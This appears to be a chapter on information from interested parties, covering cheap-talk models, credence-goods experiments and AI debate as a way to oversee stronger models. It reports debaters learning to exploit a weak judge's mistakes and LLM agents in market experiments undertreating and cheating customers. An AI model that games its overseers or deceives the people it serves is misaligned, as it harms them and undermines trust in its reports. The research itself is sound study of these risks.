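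*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts, provided that the parties can verify what they report. Milgrom and Roberts find that a sophisticated buyer who understands the seller's motives may not need a rival, because of the unravelling described earlier. Competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated or poorly informed buyer, but it can reduce or even remove the need for sophistication if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica's summary of the condition, full disclosure requires that in every state of the world, some source wants that state known.

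Adding sources does not guarantee that a deception will be exposed. If the other person with a copy of the report is a broker on commission, the broker hides the same bad reports as the owner. Two rival drug companies will each publicize a side effect that only the other's drug has, but neither wants patients to hear about one that both drugs share. A rival also needs evidence to expose a deception. If the dealer has a copy of the report only half the time, the credulous buyer still overpays for half of the bad cars.

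Opposed interests also help when sources choose what to investigate. The prosecutor in the previous section used an inexact test to win 60 convictions, 30 of them of innocent people. A defence lawyer who could order further tests on those 60 defendants would do so, because otherwise the judge would convict all 60. If the lawyer's tests were also inexact and got some guilty defendants acquitted, the prosecutor would order more. As long as the judge is unsure about a defendant, the losing side gains from another test, so testing stops only when the judge knows the truth. This assumes that both sides can order any test for free and must report the results.

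### Two advisers who can prove nothing

Suppose two financial advisers each want a client to invest 5 percentage points more than the right share, and neither can prove what that share is. They report at the same time, and the client follows the lower figure. If the right share is 40 per cent and one adviser says so, the other gains nothing by saying 45, because the client will still invest 40. Saying less than 40 would make the client invest less, which neither adviser wants, so both tell the truth.

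Battaglini (1999), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, explains why this arrangement is fragile. If the advisers confer beforehand, both can say 45, and neither has any reason to break the agreement. Occasional honest mistakes about the right share also undermine the arrangement, because the client then has to give some weight to both figures when they differ, and each adviser can gain by reporting a slightly higher one. Battaglini proves that when the answer is a single number, even a tiny chance of such mistakes eliminates every equilibrium in which both advisers report the exact truth.

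The arrangement also fails if the advisers speak in turn. The first says 45, and the second, who also wants 45, confirms it. Krishna and Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) analyzes two experts who speak in turn. In this model, consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions, though a single round of advice does not reveal everything.

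An example shows why opposed biases help and why one round is not enough. Suppose again that the right share to invest is 40. The first adviser wants the client to invest 5 points more than that, and the second wants 5 points less. The client follows the first adviser's figure unless the second objects, and then invests 10 points less than that figure.

- If the first adviser says 40, an objection would lower the investment to 30. The second adviser wants 35, so 30 is no better than 40, and there is no reason to object.
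- If the first adviser says 45, an objection lowers the investment to 35, exactly what the second adviser wants. The first adviser would have done better to tell the truth.
- If the first adviser says 55, the second objects and the client invests 45. The first adviser gets exactly the investment they wanted.

The second adviser's objection therefore deters small exaggerations but not large ones. Krishna and Morgan show that a longer debate, in which the advisers can also rebut each other, may reveal the whole truth.

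### Questions with several parts

Many decisions involve more than one number. Suppose the client must decide how much to invest in shares and how long to lock the money away. One adviser earns a commission on shares but has no stake in the length of the lock-in, while the other earns more from a long lock-in but has no stake in shares. The client can get the truth from both, however large their commissions, by asking each one only about the part in which that adviser has no stake.

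Battaglini shows that this works much more generally, even if each adviser is biased on both parts. Let (0, 0) stand for the client's ideal decision, and suppose one adviser would like 3 units more of the first thing and 1 unit more of the second. The client lets this adviser influence the decision only along a line at right angles to that bias, on which every unit added to the first thing takes 3 units away from the second. At a point (t, −3t) on the line, the adviser's loss is

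(t − 3)² + (−3t − 1)² = 10 + 10t²,

which is smallest at t = 0, the client's own ideal. The client uses the other adviser's report in the same way, along a line at right angles to that adviser's bias. Two such lines that point in different directions are enough to locate any decision in the plane.

The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, because both advisers then have a motive to mislead the client about the same thing. Otherwise, full revelation is generically possible however large the conflict of interest, as Battaglini concludes in the version published in 2002. The client must know the direction of each adviser's bias, but the advisers need not know everything about each other's preferences.

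The result also assumes that there are no limits on what the right decision could be. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that full revelation can fail without this assumption. For example, a policymaker has to divide a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants too much spent on education and a right-wing analyst wants too much spent on the military, so the policymaker asks the right-wing analyst about education and the left-wing analyst about the military. If one recommends 70 per cent of the budget for education and the other recommends 60 per cent for the military, the total exceeds the budget. The policymaker knows that at least one analyst has misreported but not which, and still has to choose a budget. If the biases are large enough and point in sufficiently different directions, every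 possible choice would reward one of the analysts for lying in some situation, so full revelation is impossible.

Ambrus and Takahashi find that full revelation remains possible if the two analysts' biases together are no more than half the greatest distance between any two possible states. Some of these equilibria require the policymaker to react oddly to conflicting reports. If almost identical reports must lead to almost the same decision, full revelation can fail however small the biases are. The policymaker can still learn something from two analysts with very large biases, as long as their biases are not completely opposed. In the Crawford–Sobel model, by contrast, a single adviser with a large enough bias conveys nothing.

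### Collusion

Sources that gain from contradicting each other may gain even more by agreeing not to. In the example with shares and a lock-in, the two advisers could agree that each will overstate the part that benefits the other. But once the lock-in adviser has exaggerated the case for shares, the shares adviser has nothing to gain by exaggerating the case for the lock-in, since the client listens to that adviser only about the lock-in. Battaglini's 1999 draft proves that when losses grow with the square of the error, no such agreement can hold if each adviser is free to break it.

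The advisers could make their agreement hold by pooling their commissions. Each would then want more shares and a longer lock-in, in the same proportions. Their biases would lie along the same line, and the client's method would fail. A client who relies on rival advisers therefore needs to know about payments between them as well as the payments each receives.

### Two sources with one origin

Two sources can also repeat the same falsehood without colluding, because both got it from the same place. Suppose each source has a 20 per cent chance of being deceptive. If they are independent, both are deceptive 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of the time. If both repeat a single origin, both are deceptive 20 per cent of the time, the same as for one source. The table also covers cases in which the listener does not know whether the sources share an origin. In the table, a deceptive source is assumed to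 always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

| Chance that the sources share an origin | Both are deceptive | They disagree | Their answer is right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| 25% | 8% | 24% | 89% |
| 50% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence than one source's word, and disagreement warns the listener that at least one of them is wrong. Sources with a common origin never disagree, so a listener who mistakes them for independent ones will be overconfident. For example, suppose two such sources are each right 80 per cent of the time about a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. The listener will be 94 per cent sure of their shared answer, when only 80 per cent is justified.

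Consulting more sources doesn't remove the risk that they all copied the same origin. If there is a one-in-ten chance that they did, and a one-in-five chance that the origin is deceptive, the chance that all the sources are deceptive never falls below 2 per cent, however many the listener consults. Finding out where two sources got their information is therefore often more useful than looking for a third. A deceiver benefits from hiding a shared origin, and can make one claim look like several independent ones by passing it to people who will repeat it honestly.

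### When the listener cannot follow the argument

A listener who hears two sources contradict each other knows that at least one is wrong, but may not know which. If two advocates always argue opposite sides, whatever the truth is, their disagreement gives the listener no information. The listener then benefits only if able to judge their arguments. Someone who sides with the truth 60 per cent of the time gains something from the dispute, but someone who always sides with the more skilled speaker learns only which advocate is more skilled.

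In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this kind of contest as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. They assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, a system that wants to win has a reason to be honest, even when the judge could not have found the answer alone. They supported the idea with experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images.

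### Experiments with AI debaters

Later experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. In the version that Julian Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023, the experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. The judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They were more accurate under debate, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of their errors under consultancy occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

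In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues extended this to language models, again with the text hidden from the judge. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. With a single adviser, greater persuasiveness made judges less accurate because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) recounts, they agreed more often with stronger advisers.

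Debate may have helped in these experiments partly because the debaters found relevant passages for the judge. In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave judges the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser's answer is assigned at random and a judge who always believes it will be right only half the time. If the adviser could choose its own answer and was right 80 per cent of the time, the same judge would be too. Beating consultancy therefore shows that debate protects listeners from an adviser that is wrong half the time, which is much less reliable than most advisers people choose to consult.

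Recent studies also measured what judges believed beforehand. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. The table compares judges' accuracy before and after the debates and includes three of the AI judges that Carro and colleagues tested.

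| Judge | Study | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on COVID-19 claims | Rahman and colleagues | up 6.9 points | down 1.3 points |
| People, on obscure science and technology | Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Carro and colleagues | 84.9% to 90.4% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Carro and colleagues | 85.3% to 79.0% | 84.4% to 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Carro and colleagues | 72.3% to 47.5% | not tested |

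Debate helped people in both studies, while a single adviser did not. The improvement to 57.6 per cent is weak evidence, though, partly because the debate group happened to start well below 50 per cent. Judging by the percentages, the group also had only about 90 judges, too few to distinguish 57.6 per cent reliably from chance. Including the people who read a debate before a group discussion raises the figure to 61.3 per cent, which is firmer evidence. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time.

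Debate made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, was fairly accurate before the debate but slightly below chance after hearing both sides. For a judge this weak, the argument against the true answer lowered accuracy more than the argument for it raised it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a more specific explanation of when debate works. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and an equally strong critic could agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a fairer kind of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer without a critic. The judges' score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised it by 7 to 16 points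 in three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, and had no effect in the other two.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might offer an input on which the program would fail, and the judge could work through it. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's objections instead of checking them. One judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent when there was one. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the critic's greater ability from that of the judge's checking, or either from the effect of the models'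 general ability.

On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second model that also proposed and defended an answer did not help the judge as much as debate did, because it added advocacy but no independent check. Rebuttals also made no measurable difference, although they make full revelation possible in Krishna and Morgan's model. The likely reason is that their client cannot check anything, so the experts have to discipline each other, while these judges could check the critic's first objection for themselves.

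### Does the truth have an advantage?

Researchers still disagree about whether the truth has an advantage before a judge who cannot check the claims. It may have one because a false position is more likely to require contradictions or faulty reasoning, which a listener may notice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments with single persuaders that partly support this. At the first encounter, people responded differently to true and false claims when they could discuss them with the AI system, but not when it gave only a hint.

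The truth's advantage was smaller for AI persuaders than for human ones, which may mean that it shrinks as persuaders become more skilled. In these experiments, the true answer was also the one the AI systems would have given anyway, so they may have argued better for it because it was their own opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect. If this explains the advantage, the truth would have little advantage with a model whose developers had biased it towards a falsehood.

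Carro and colleagues found signs that a mistaken belief can even have an advantage over a correct one. They instructed some AI judges to start with the correct general belief and others with the mistaken one, then had panels of these judges read a debate and discuss it. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges who alone held the right answer gave it up 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who alone held the wrong one. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed, to 19 and 26 per cent respectively. The difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. The judges may also have held the mistaken belief more stubbornly because of how they responded to the instructions, so this is weak evidence that false arguments are more persuasive in general.

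A more theoretical worry is obfuscated arguments, which are persuasive but too complicated for the judge to evaluate. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the faulty step, so the judge has to weigh a detailed case against a vague denial. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a modified form of debate to reduce this risk.

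Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained to win debates decided by a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did train models this way. In one, training with a weaker judge improved accuracy on math problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. In the other, models trained through debate exploited flaws in the reward less than models trained with a standard method.

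The evidence for a truth advantage is strongest when an opponent can reduce a claim the judge cannot assess to a smaller one the judge can, such as whether a text contains a certain passage or a program fails on a certain input. When no such smaller claim exists, the best evidence is the modest improvement among Carro and colleagues' human judges, who could rely only on the arguments.

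## Expert markets: experiments that remove one condition at a time

Comparing experts takes time and money, so most people with a toothache or a broken washing machine go to just one, who diagnoses the problem, fixes it and charges for the work. Economists call such services credence goods, a term Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced in 1973. In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) define them as goods and services for which an expert knows more than the consumer about the quality the consumer needs.

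All four conditions for deception tend to hold in these markets. The expert makes the diagnosis, the customer acts on it, the expert earns more from some treatments than from others, and a customer whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part. Experimenters can set up a small market like this, change one condition and see whether the cheating stops.

An expert can cheat the customer in three ways:

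- Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem.
- Overtreatment means doing more than the problem requires.
- Overcharging means billing for a more expensive service than the expert provided.

A taxi driver can undertreat a passenger by failing to reach the destination, overtreat by taking a roundabout route, or overcharge by tampering with the meter. Customers usually discover undertreatment because they still have the problem, but only after they have paid. They may never discover overtreatment or overcharging.

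### A market with two treatments

In the standard experimental market, a customer has either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and does not know which. The customer receives 10 if the problem is solved and nothing otherwise. A minor treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only minor problems, while a major treatment costs 6 and solves both. Experts post a whole-number price for each treatment. Customers see the prices and either choose an expert, whose treatment and bill they must then accept, or stay out and receive 1.6.

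In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) works out what purely selfish players would do if four experts competed for four customers and an expert without customers earned nothing. If every customer gets the right treatment, a minor problem produces a gain of 10 − 2 = 8 and a serious one a gain of 10 − 6 = 4. The average is 6, so the four customers and four experts can together earn 24.

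With no rules, the expert always does best to provide the minor treatment and charge the higher price, p. The customer expects this and knows that the treatment will work half the time, for an average gain of

0.5 × 10 − p = 5 − p.

This beats staying out only if p is 3.4 or less, so the highest whole-number price customers will accept is 3. Experts would earn nothing at a price of 2, so they all charge 3 and earn 1 per customer. Customers earn 2 on average, and total income is 4 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 12. Undertreatment eliminates half of the possible gains, even though customers expect it and pay a price that allows for it.

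Now suppose customers can verify which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the price posted for it. They still cannot tell whether they needed it. The expert's choice then depends on the markup on each treatment, which is its price minus its cost. If the expert posts prices of 3 for the minor treatment and 6 for the major one, the markups are 1 and 0, and the customer can predict that every problem will get the minor treatment. With prices of 2 and 7, the markups are 0 and 1, and every problem will get the major treatment. With prices of 3 and 7, both markups are 1, so the expert has no reason to prefer either treatment.

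Customers gain 2 on average from the expert who always undertreats, 3 from the one who always overtreats, and 5 from the one with equal markups, if experts are honest when they have nothing to gain from cheating. Competition therefore pushes experts towards prices of 3 and 7, and total income rises to 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. Without verifiability, the same price list would be worthless, because an expert could provide the minor treatment, charge 7 and earn 5. Verifiability makes equal markups credible, and those markups remove the goal divergence without giving the customer any more information about the diagnosis.

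Under liability, the expert must solve the problem but may charge either price, so always charges the higher one. The right treatments cost 4 on average, so competition brings that price down to 5. Customers pay 5, gain 5 and know their problem will be solved, and total income is again 24. Experts charge for the major treatment even when they provide the minor one, but customers expected that price when they agreed.

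| | Treatment | Price paid | Customer's average income | Expert's average income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | Always minor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | The right one | 3 or 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | The right one | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

### What people did

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (*The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students. They ran 16 versions of the experiment, one for each combination of liability, verifiability, competition and recognizable experts being present or absent. Participants played for 16 rounds in groups of four experts and four customers. After each round, customers could tell from their earnings whether the treatment had worked, but not which treatment they had needed.

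In the basic version, each customer was paired at random with one anonymous expert, and both received 1.6 if they did not trade. An expert who could charge only 3 would earn 1, so the theory predicts no trade without rules. With liability, verifiability or both, it predicts full trade and the right treatments. The next table shows the results, with efficiency measured as the share of the possible gains from trade that people achieved.

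| | No rules | Verifiable treatment | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Serious problems undertreated | 53% | 60% | ruled out | ruled out |
| Minor problems overtreated | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging after a minor treatment | 88% | ruled out | 75% | ruled out |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Customer's income per round | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

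Liability had almost exactly the predicted effect, while verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. Without liability, customers earned less on average than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market. They learned from bad experiences. After a treatment that worked, 57 per cent traded again in the next round, compared with 32 per cent after one that failed. But they learned slowly, because a customer with a minor problem could not discover that the expert was a cheat.

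With no rules, 27 per cent of experts were honest at their own expense and gave the appropriate treatment in every round, so the market did better than the theory predicts. A similar share always provided the minor treatment and charged the higher price.

### Why verifiable treatment did not help

Verifiability was predicted to lead experts to set equal markups, but only about 4 per cent of the posted price pairs had them, and about 95 per cent made the minor treatment more profitable. The most common prices were 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. These look fair because an honest expert and the customer would each earn 3 on average. But the markups are 4 and 2, so the expert earns 2 more by undertreating a serious problem. Half of the customers traded, although they could have worked this out from the price list.

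Equal markups did not guarantee honesty either. With such prices, experts overtreated 40 per cent of minor problems, compared with 5 per cent across all verifiable prices. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, an expert who treats a minor problem honestly earns 2, while the customer earns 6. If the expert provides the major treatment instead, both earn 2. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some experts disliked earning less than their customers and could close the gap without reducing their own earnings.

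This exposes a weakness in aligning rewards. With equal markups, the expert has no financial reason to cheat but also loses nothing by cheating, so even a small motive, such as envy, can determine whether the expert cheats. Such motives matter less under liability. It rules out undertreatment, and an expert who can charge the higher price anyway gains nothing by overtreating, because the unnecessary treatment costs the expert 4 more and leaves the customer's income unchanged.

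*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* had suggested that mechanics hand over the parts they replace. Dulleck and colleagues note the irony that their own experiment casts doubt on this advice. Getting the old part back proves that the mechanic replaced it, but a driver who cannot judge the part's condition still does not know whether it was worn out.

### Reputation and competition

In some versions, customers could recognize experts they had dealt with before but did not learn how those experts had treated other customers. In some, customers could choose among all four experts after seeing their prices. The table shows how efficient each market was.

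| | One expert, anonymous | One expert, recognizable | Choice of experts, anonymous | Choice of experts, recognizable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiable treatment | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Both | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Without rules, recognizable experts attracted more customers than anonymous ones (63 per cent traded, compared with 45) and overcharged less often (62 per cent, compared with 88). But they undertreated 56 per cent of serious problems, about as many as anonymous experts. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that the chance to build a reputation may have made customers too trusting. A good record is weak evidence of honesty here, because honest experts and cheats both solve minor problems.

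Competition lowered prices by about 2 and brought in more customers, but it did not make experts more honest. In the market without rules, 73 per cent of customers traded when they could choose among experts, but experts undertreated 73 per cent of serious problems. Customers could compare prices, so experts competed on price. In the previous section, a rival could help by exposing a false claim, but no expert in this market could examine another's diagnosis.

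Verifiability did help when customers could choose between experts. When customers could also recognize the experts, efficiency was 46 per cent with verifiable treatment and 14 per cent without it, and experts undertreated 36 per cent of serious problems instead of 64 per cent. The conclusion that verifiability barely matters is therefore too strong for competitive markets, although liability was still about twice as effective there.

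### The limits of liability

Liability in the laboratory was perfect because the experimenters removed the option to undertreat customers, rather than fining experts who did it. In real markets, someone has to discover undertreatment, prove it and collect a penalty, so an expert may still undertreat and hope not to be caught, as in the inspection game.

Proof can be hard to obtain. A patient knows whether a treatment relieved their pain, but a court cannot easily check. The result may also depend on the customer's behaviour, as when a driver neglects a properly repaired engine. Experts in the experiment always diagnosed correctly, but a doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis and fears a lawsuit has a reason to overtreat. With one expert per customer, people also paid more on average with liability (7.77) than without it (7.08).

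Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023), in *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, identify another limit in a theoretical model where a major repair may cost the expert either a lot or a little. With liability alone, some serious problems remain unsolved in equilibrium. Adding verifiability leads experts to fix some minor problems with costly major repairs, but still improves social welfare overall. Verifiability may therefore be a more useful supplement to liability than the students' results suggest.

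### Taxis, dentists and computers

Overtreatment was rare in the basic experiment but is a serious concern in medicine. Dulleck and colleagues point out that the experts in their experiment set their own prices and almost never made the major treatment more profitable. Doctors often work with fees that someone else has set. Jonathan Gruber and co-authors found that the frequency of Caesarean deliveries in the United States responded to the fee difference between Caesarean and normal births. Insured patients also have less reason to object to an unnecessary treatment.

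In a Swiss study cited by the economist Winand Emons, the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a member of a physician's family to have one of seven major operations. This fits the idea that surgeons overtreat people who know less, though doctors' families may also differ in their health or their attitude to surgery.

Field experiments avoid that problem by sending the same kind of customer to many experts and changing one detail. In a study published in 2013, Loukas Balafoutas and colleagues had undercover passengers take 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, as Greeks from elsewhere or as foreigners. A Greek visitor may not know the way but can be expected to know how Greek taxis charge. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed unfamiliar with the city, and were more likely to manipulate the bill for those who seemed unfamiliar with the local tariffs.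 Because the kind of fraud depended on what the passenger seemed not to know, the study is strong evidence that the information advantage matters.

Other experiments varied who would pay the bill. In a later experiment with 400 taxi rides in Athens, some passengers mentioned that their employer would reimburse them, which made them about 13 per cent more likely to pay more than the correct fare. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter found a larger effect in a 2016 study in which they took computers with a broken memory module to repair shops in Austria. The average bill was about €70 when insurance wasn't mentioned, and more than 80 per cent higher when the shop learned that insurance would cover it. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and from charges for more working time than the repair took.

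Insurance gave customers less reason to care about the bill, without changing what they or the shops knew about computers. Repair shops surveyed afterwards mostly explained the higher prices in this way. A verification gap can therefore widen even when checking gets no harder, because someone who loses little from a false bill has little reason to question it. The insurer does lose money, but it is not there to question the bill when the customer collects the computer.

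In a study published in 2020, Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland, and 28 per cent of them recommended treatment anyway. A field study cannot establish what a dentist believed, so some of them may have been mistaken or unusually cautious. But dentists with signs of spare capacity recommended unnecessary treatment significantly more often. Honest mistakes should not depend on how full a dentist's schedule is, so some of these recommendations probably had a financial motive.

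The patient sometimes signalled being better informed, but this did not significantly reduce overtreatment. In a field experiment on repairs that Erlei cites, customers likewise did no better if they could diagnose the problem themselves, but online ratings improved their outcomes. Being able to compare experiences with other customers may help more than knowing a little about the subject. The students in the laboratory could not compare experiences, which may be one reason reputation had so little effect there.

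### Markets of AI agents

Researchers have recently run the same market with language models in place of people. Erlei used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, to play four experts and four customers for a single round. In each market, he either gave the experts no objective or told them to maximize their own income, care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or maximize their combined income with the customer. Customers saw the experts' prices but not their instructions. He ran 40 markets for each combination of instruction and rule.

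Without liability, no customer in any of these markets chose an expert, whether or not treatments were verifiable, while every customer did with liability. The experts usually charged too much, and customers assumed that they would cheat. Customers were right about experts told to maximize their own income and those given no instruction, but wrong about experts told to maximize total income. Those experts treated customers honestly, and even set nearly equal markups when treatments were verifiable, but attracted no customers. The customers who avoided experts were never deceived, but they also gave up every gain they could have made from honest ones.

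About 300 experts and 300 customers recruited online in the United States played the same single-round game. About two thirds of these customers chose an expert even without rules, and nearly four fifths did so with liability. Verifiability again made no difference. Only 15 to 20 per cent of the experts overcharged, while the students in the 2011 experiment overcharged in 88 per cent of the relevant cases. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the students played 16 rounds, mostly under different incentives and conditions. But such a large gap suggests that these experimental markets are more useful for learning which rules reduce fraud than for predicting how much fraud to expect.

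Erlei also had people choose among AI experts that were trying to maximize their own income. Without rules, 44 to 50 per cent of customers chose any of them, compared with 66 per cent when the experts were human. With liability, it made no difference whether the expert was human or AI.

Equal markups do not always keep experts honest. In one version, the AI experts saw 300 examples of choices from the human market and then set prices of 4 and 8 for verifiable treatments. These prices gave equal markups and attracted 67 per cent of customers, as many as human experts did. The AI experts then undertreated every customer with a serious problem, although they would have earned just as much by being honest. The theory assumes that an expert who gains nothing from cheating will be honest, but customers who relied on that assumption here were wrong.

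### Sixteen rounds with GPT-5.1

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the exercise with GPT-5.1 and included markets that lasted 16 rounds. Customers there were at first reluctant to trade with self-interested experts, but prices soon fell, and from the fourth round almost all customers took part, even though the experts kept cheating. The next table gives the share of serious problems that experts undertreated in markets without rules, and the students' results from the matching versions of the 2011 experiment.

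| Experts | Customers cannot recognize experts | Customers can recognize experts |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own income | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total income | 6% | 3% |

The instruction mattered far more than reputation. Customers could have punished a cheat by going elsewhere, but they mostly looked for low prices. In a single-round market with verifiable treatments, for example, they all accepted typical prices of 4 and 7, which gave experts a reason to undertreat, and all refused prices of 5 and 9, which did not. A customer can expect to gain only 1 at prices of 4 and 7, less than the 1.6 from staying out, but would gain 3 from an honest expert at 5 and 9.

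Recognizable experts seemed to reduce total income when they were selfish and to raise it when they had no stated objective. Some of this apparent effect of reputation may be luck. If experts undertreat every serious problem and half of all problems are serious, a market can earn at most 12 per round on average. Erlei and Meub report about 15 for selfish experts whom customers could not recognize, so probably more than half of the problems in that market were minor. The undertreatment rates do not have this weakness, because they count only serious problems.

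Concern for others also caused problems. Experts told to care about fairness often overtreated minor problems, which narrowed the gap between their own income and the customer's, as some of the students had done. Experts told to maximize total income charged so little that they lost money over the 16 rounds, so a business would soon stop using them.

These results also don't show that GPT-5.1 would cheat a patient whenever it could. An expert told that its "only objective" is its own payoff is following instructions when it undertreats. The experts given no objective are better evidence, but their prompt also told them to find a strategy for the game, and the instructions called the two sides "Player A" and "Player B", without mentioning a sick person or a broken car. Both studies relied on a single model for their main results, and newer models may behave differently.

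### Showing customers the instructions

If an AI expert's honesty depends on its instructions, customers would benefit from seeing them. Erlei tested this by letting human experts delegate their decisions to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its objective. Most delegated, and they most often chose to maximize either total income or their own income. About 20 per cent chose fairness.

Without rules, efficiency was 0.52 when the experts' objectives were hidden and 0.74 when customers could see them. Erlei divides actual income by the maximum possible, so these figures are not comparable with the percentages from 2011. The share of customers who chose any expert rose from 66 to 80 per cent. The share who chose a self-interested AI expert, whose low prices had attracted customers, fell from 53 to 11 per cent, while the share who chose one that maximized total income rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

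Disclosure had a different effect when every AI expert maximized its owner's income. Fewer customers chose an expert (56 per cent instead of 70) and efficiency hardly changed, but customers earned 2.1 on average instead of 1.2. Disclosure helped people avoid bad deals or choose a human expert instead, though it did not make any expert more honest.

Disclosure worked much better here than in the coin-jar experiment, where advisers who revealed a conflict of interest exaggerated more. Customers in Erlei's market could go to another expert, and the disclosed objective largely determined how the AI system would treat them. The human experts also did not know that customers might see the objective they chose. If they had known, selfish experts would have had a reason to choose one that was more attractive to customers.

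The disclosed objectives were always true, because the experimenter reported them. A real company could advertise one objective and give its system another. Erlei acknowledges that without regulation, customers would probably treat such disclosures as cheap talk. An inspector could solve part of this problem by comparing the published instructions with the ones in use, which would not require expertise in dentistry or engine repair.
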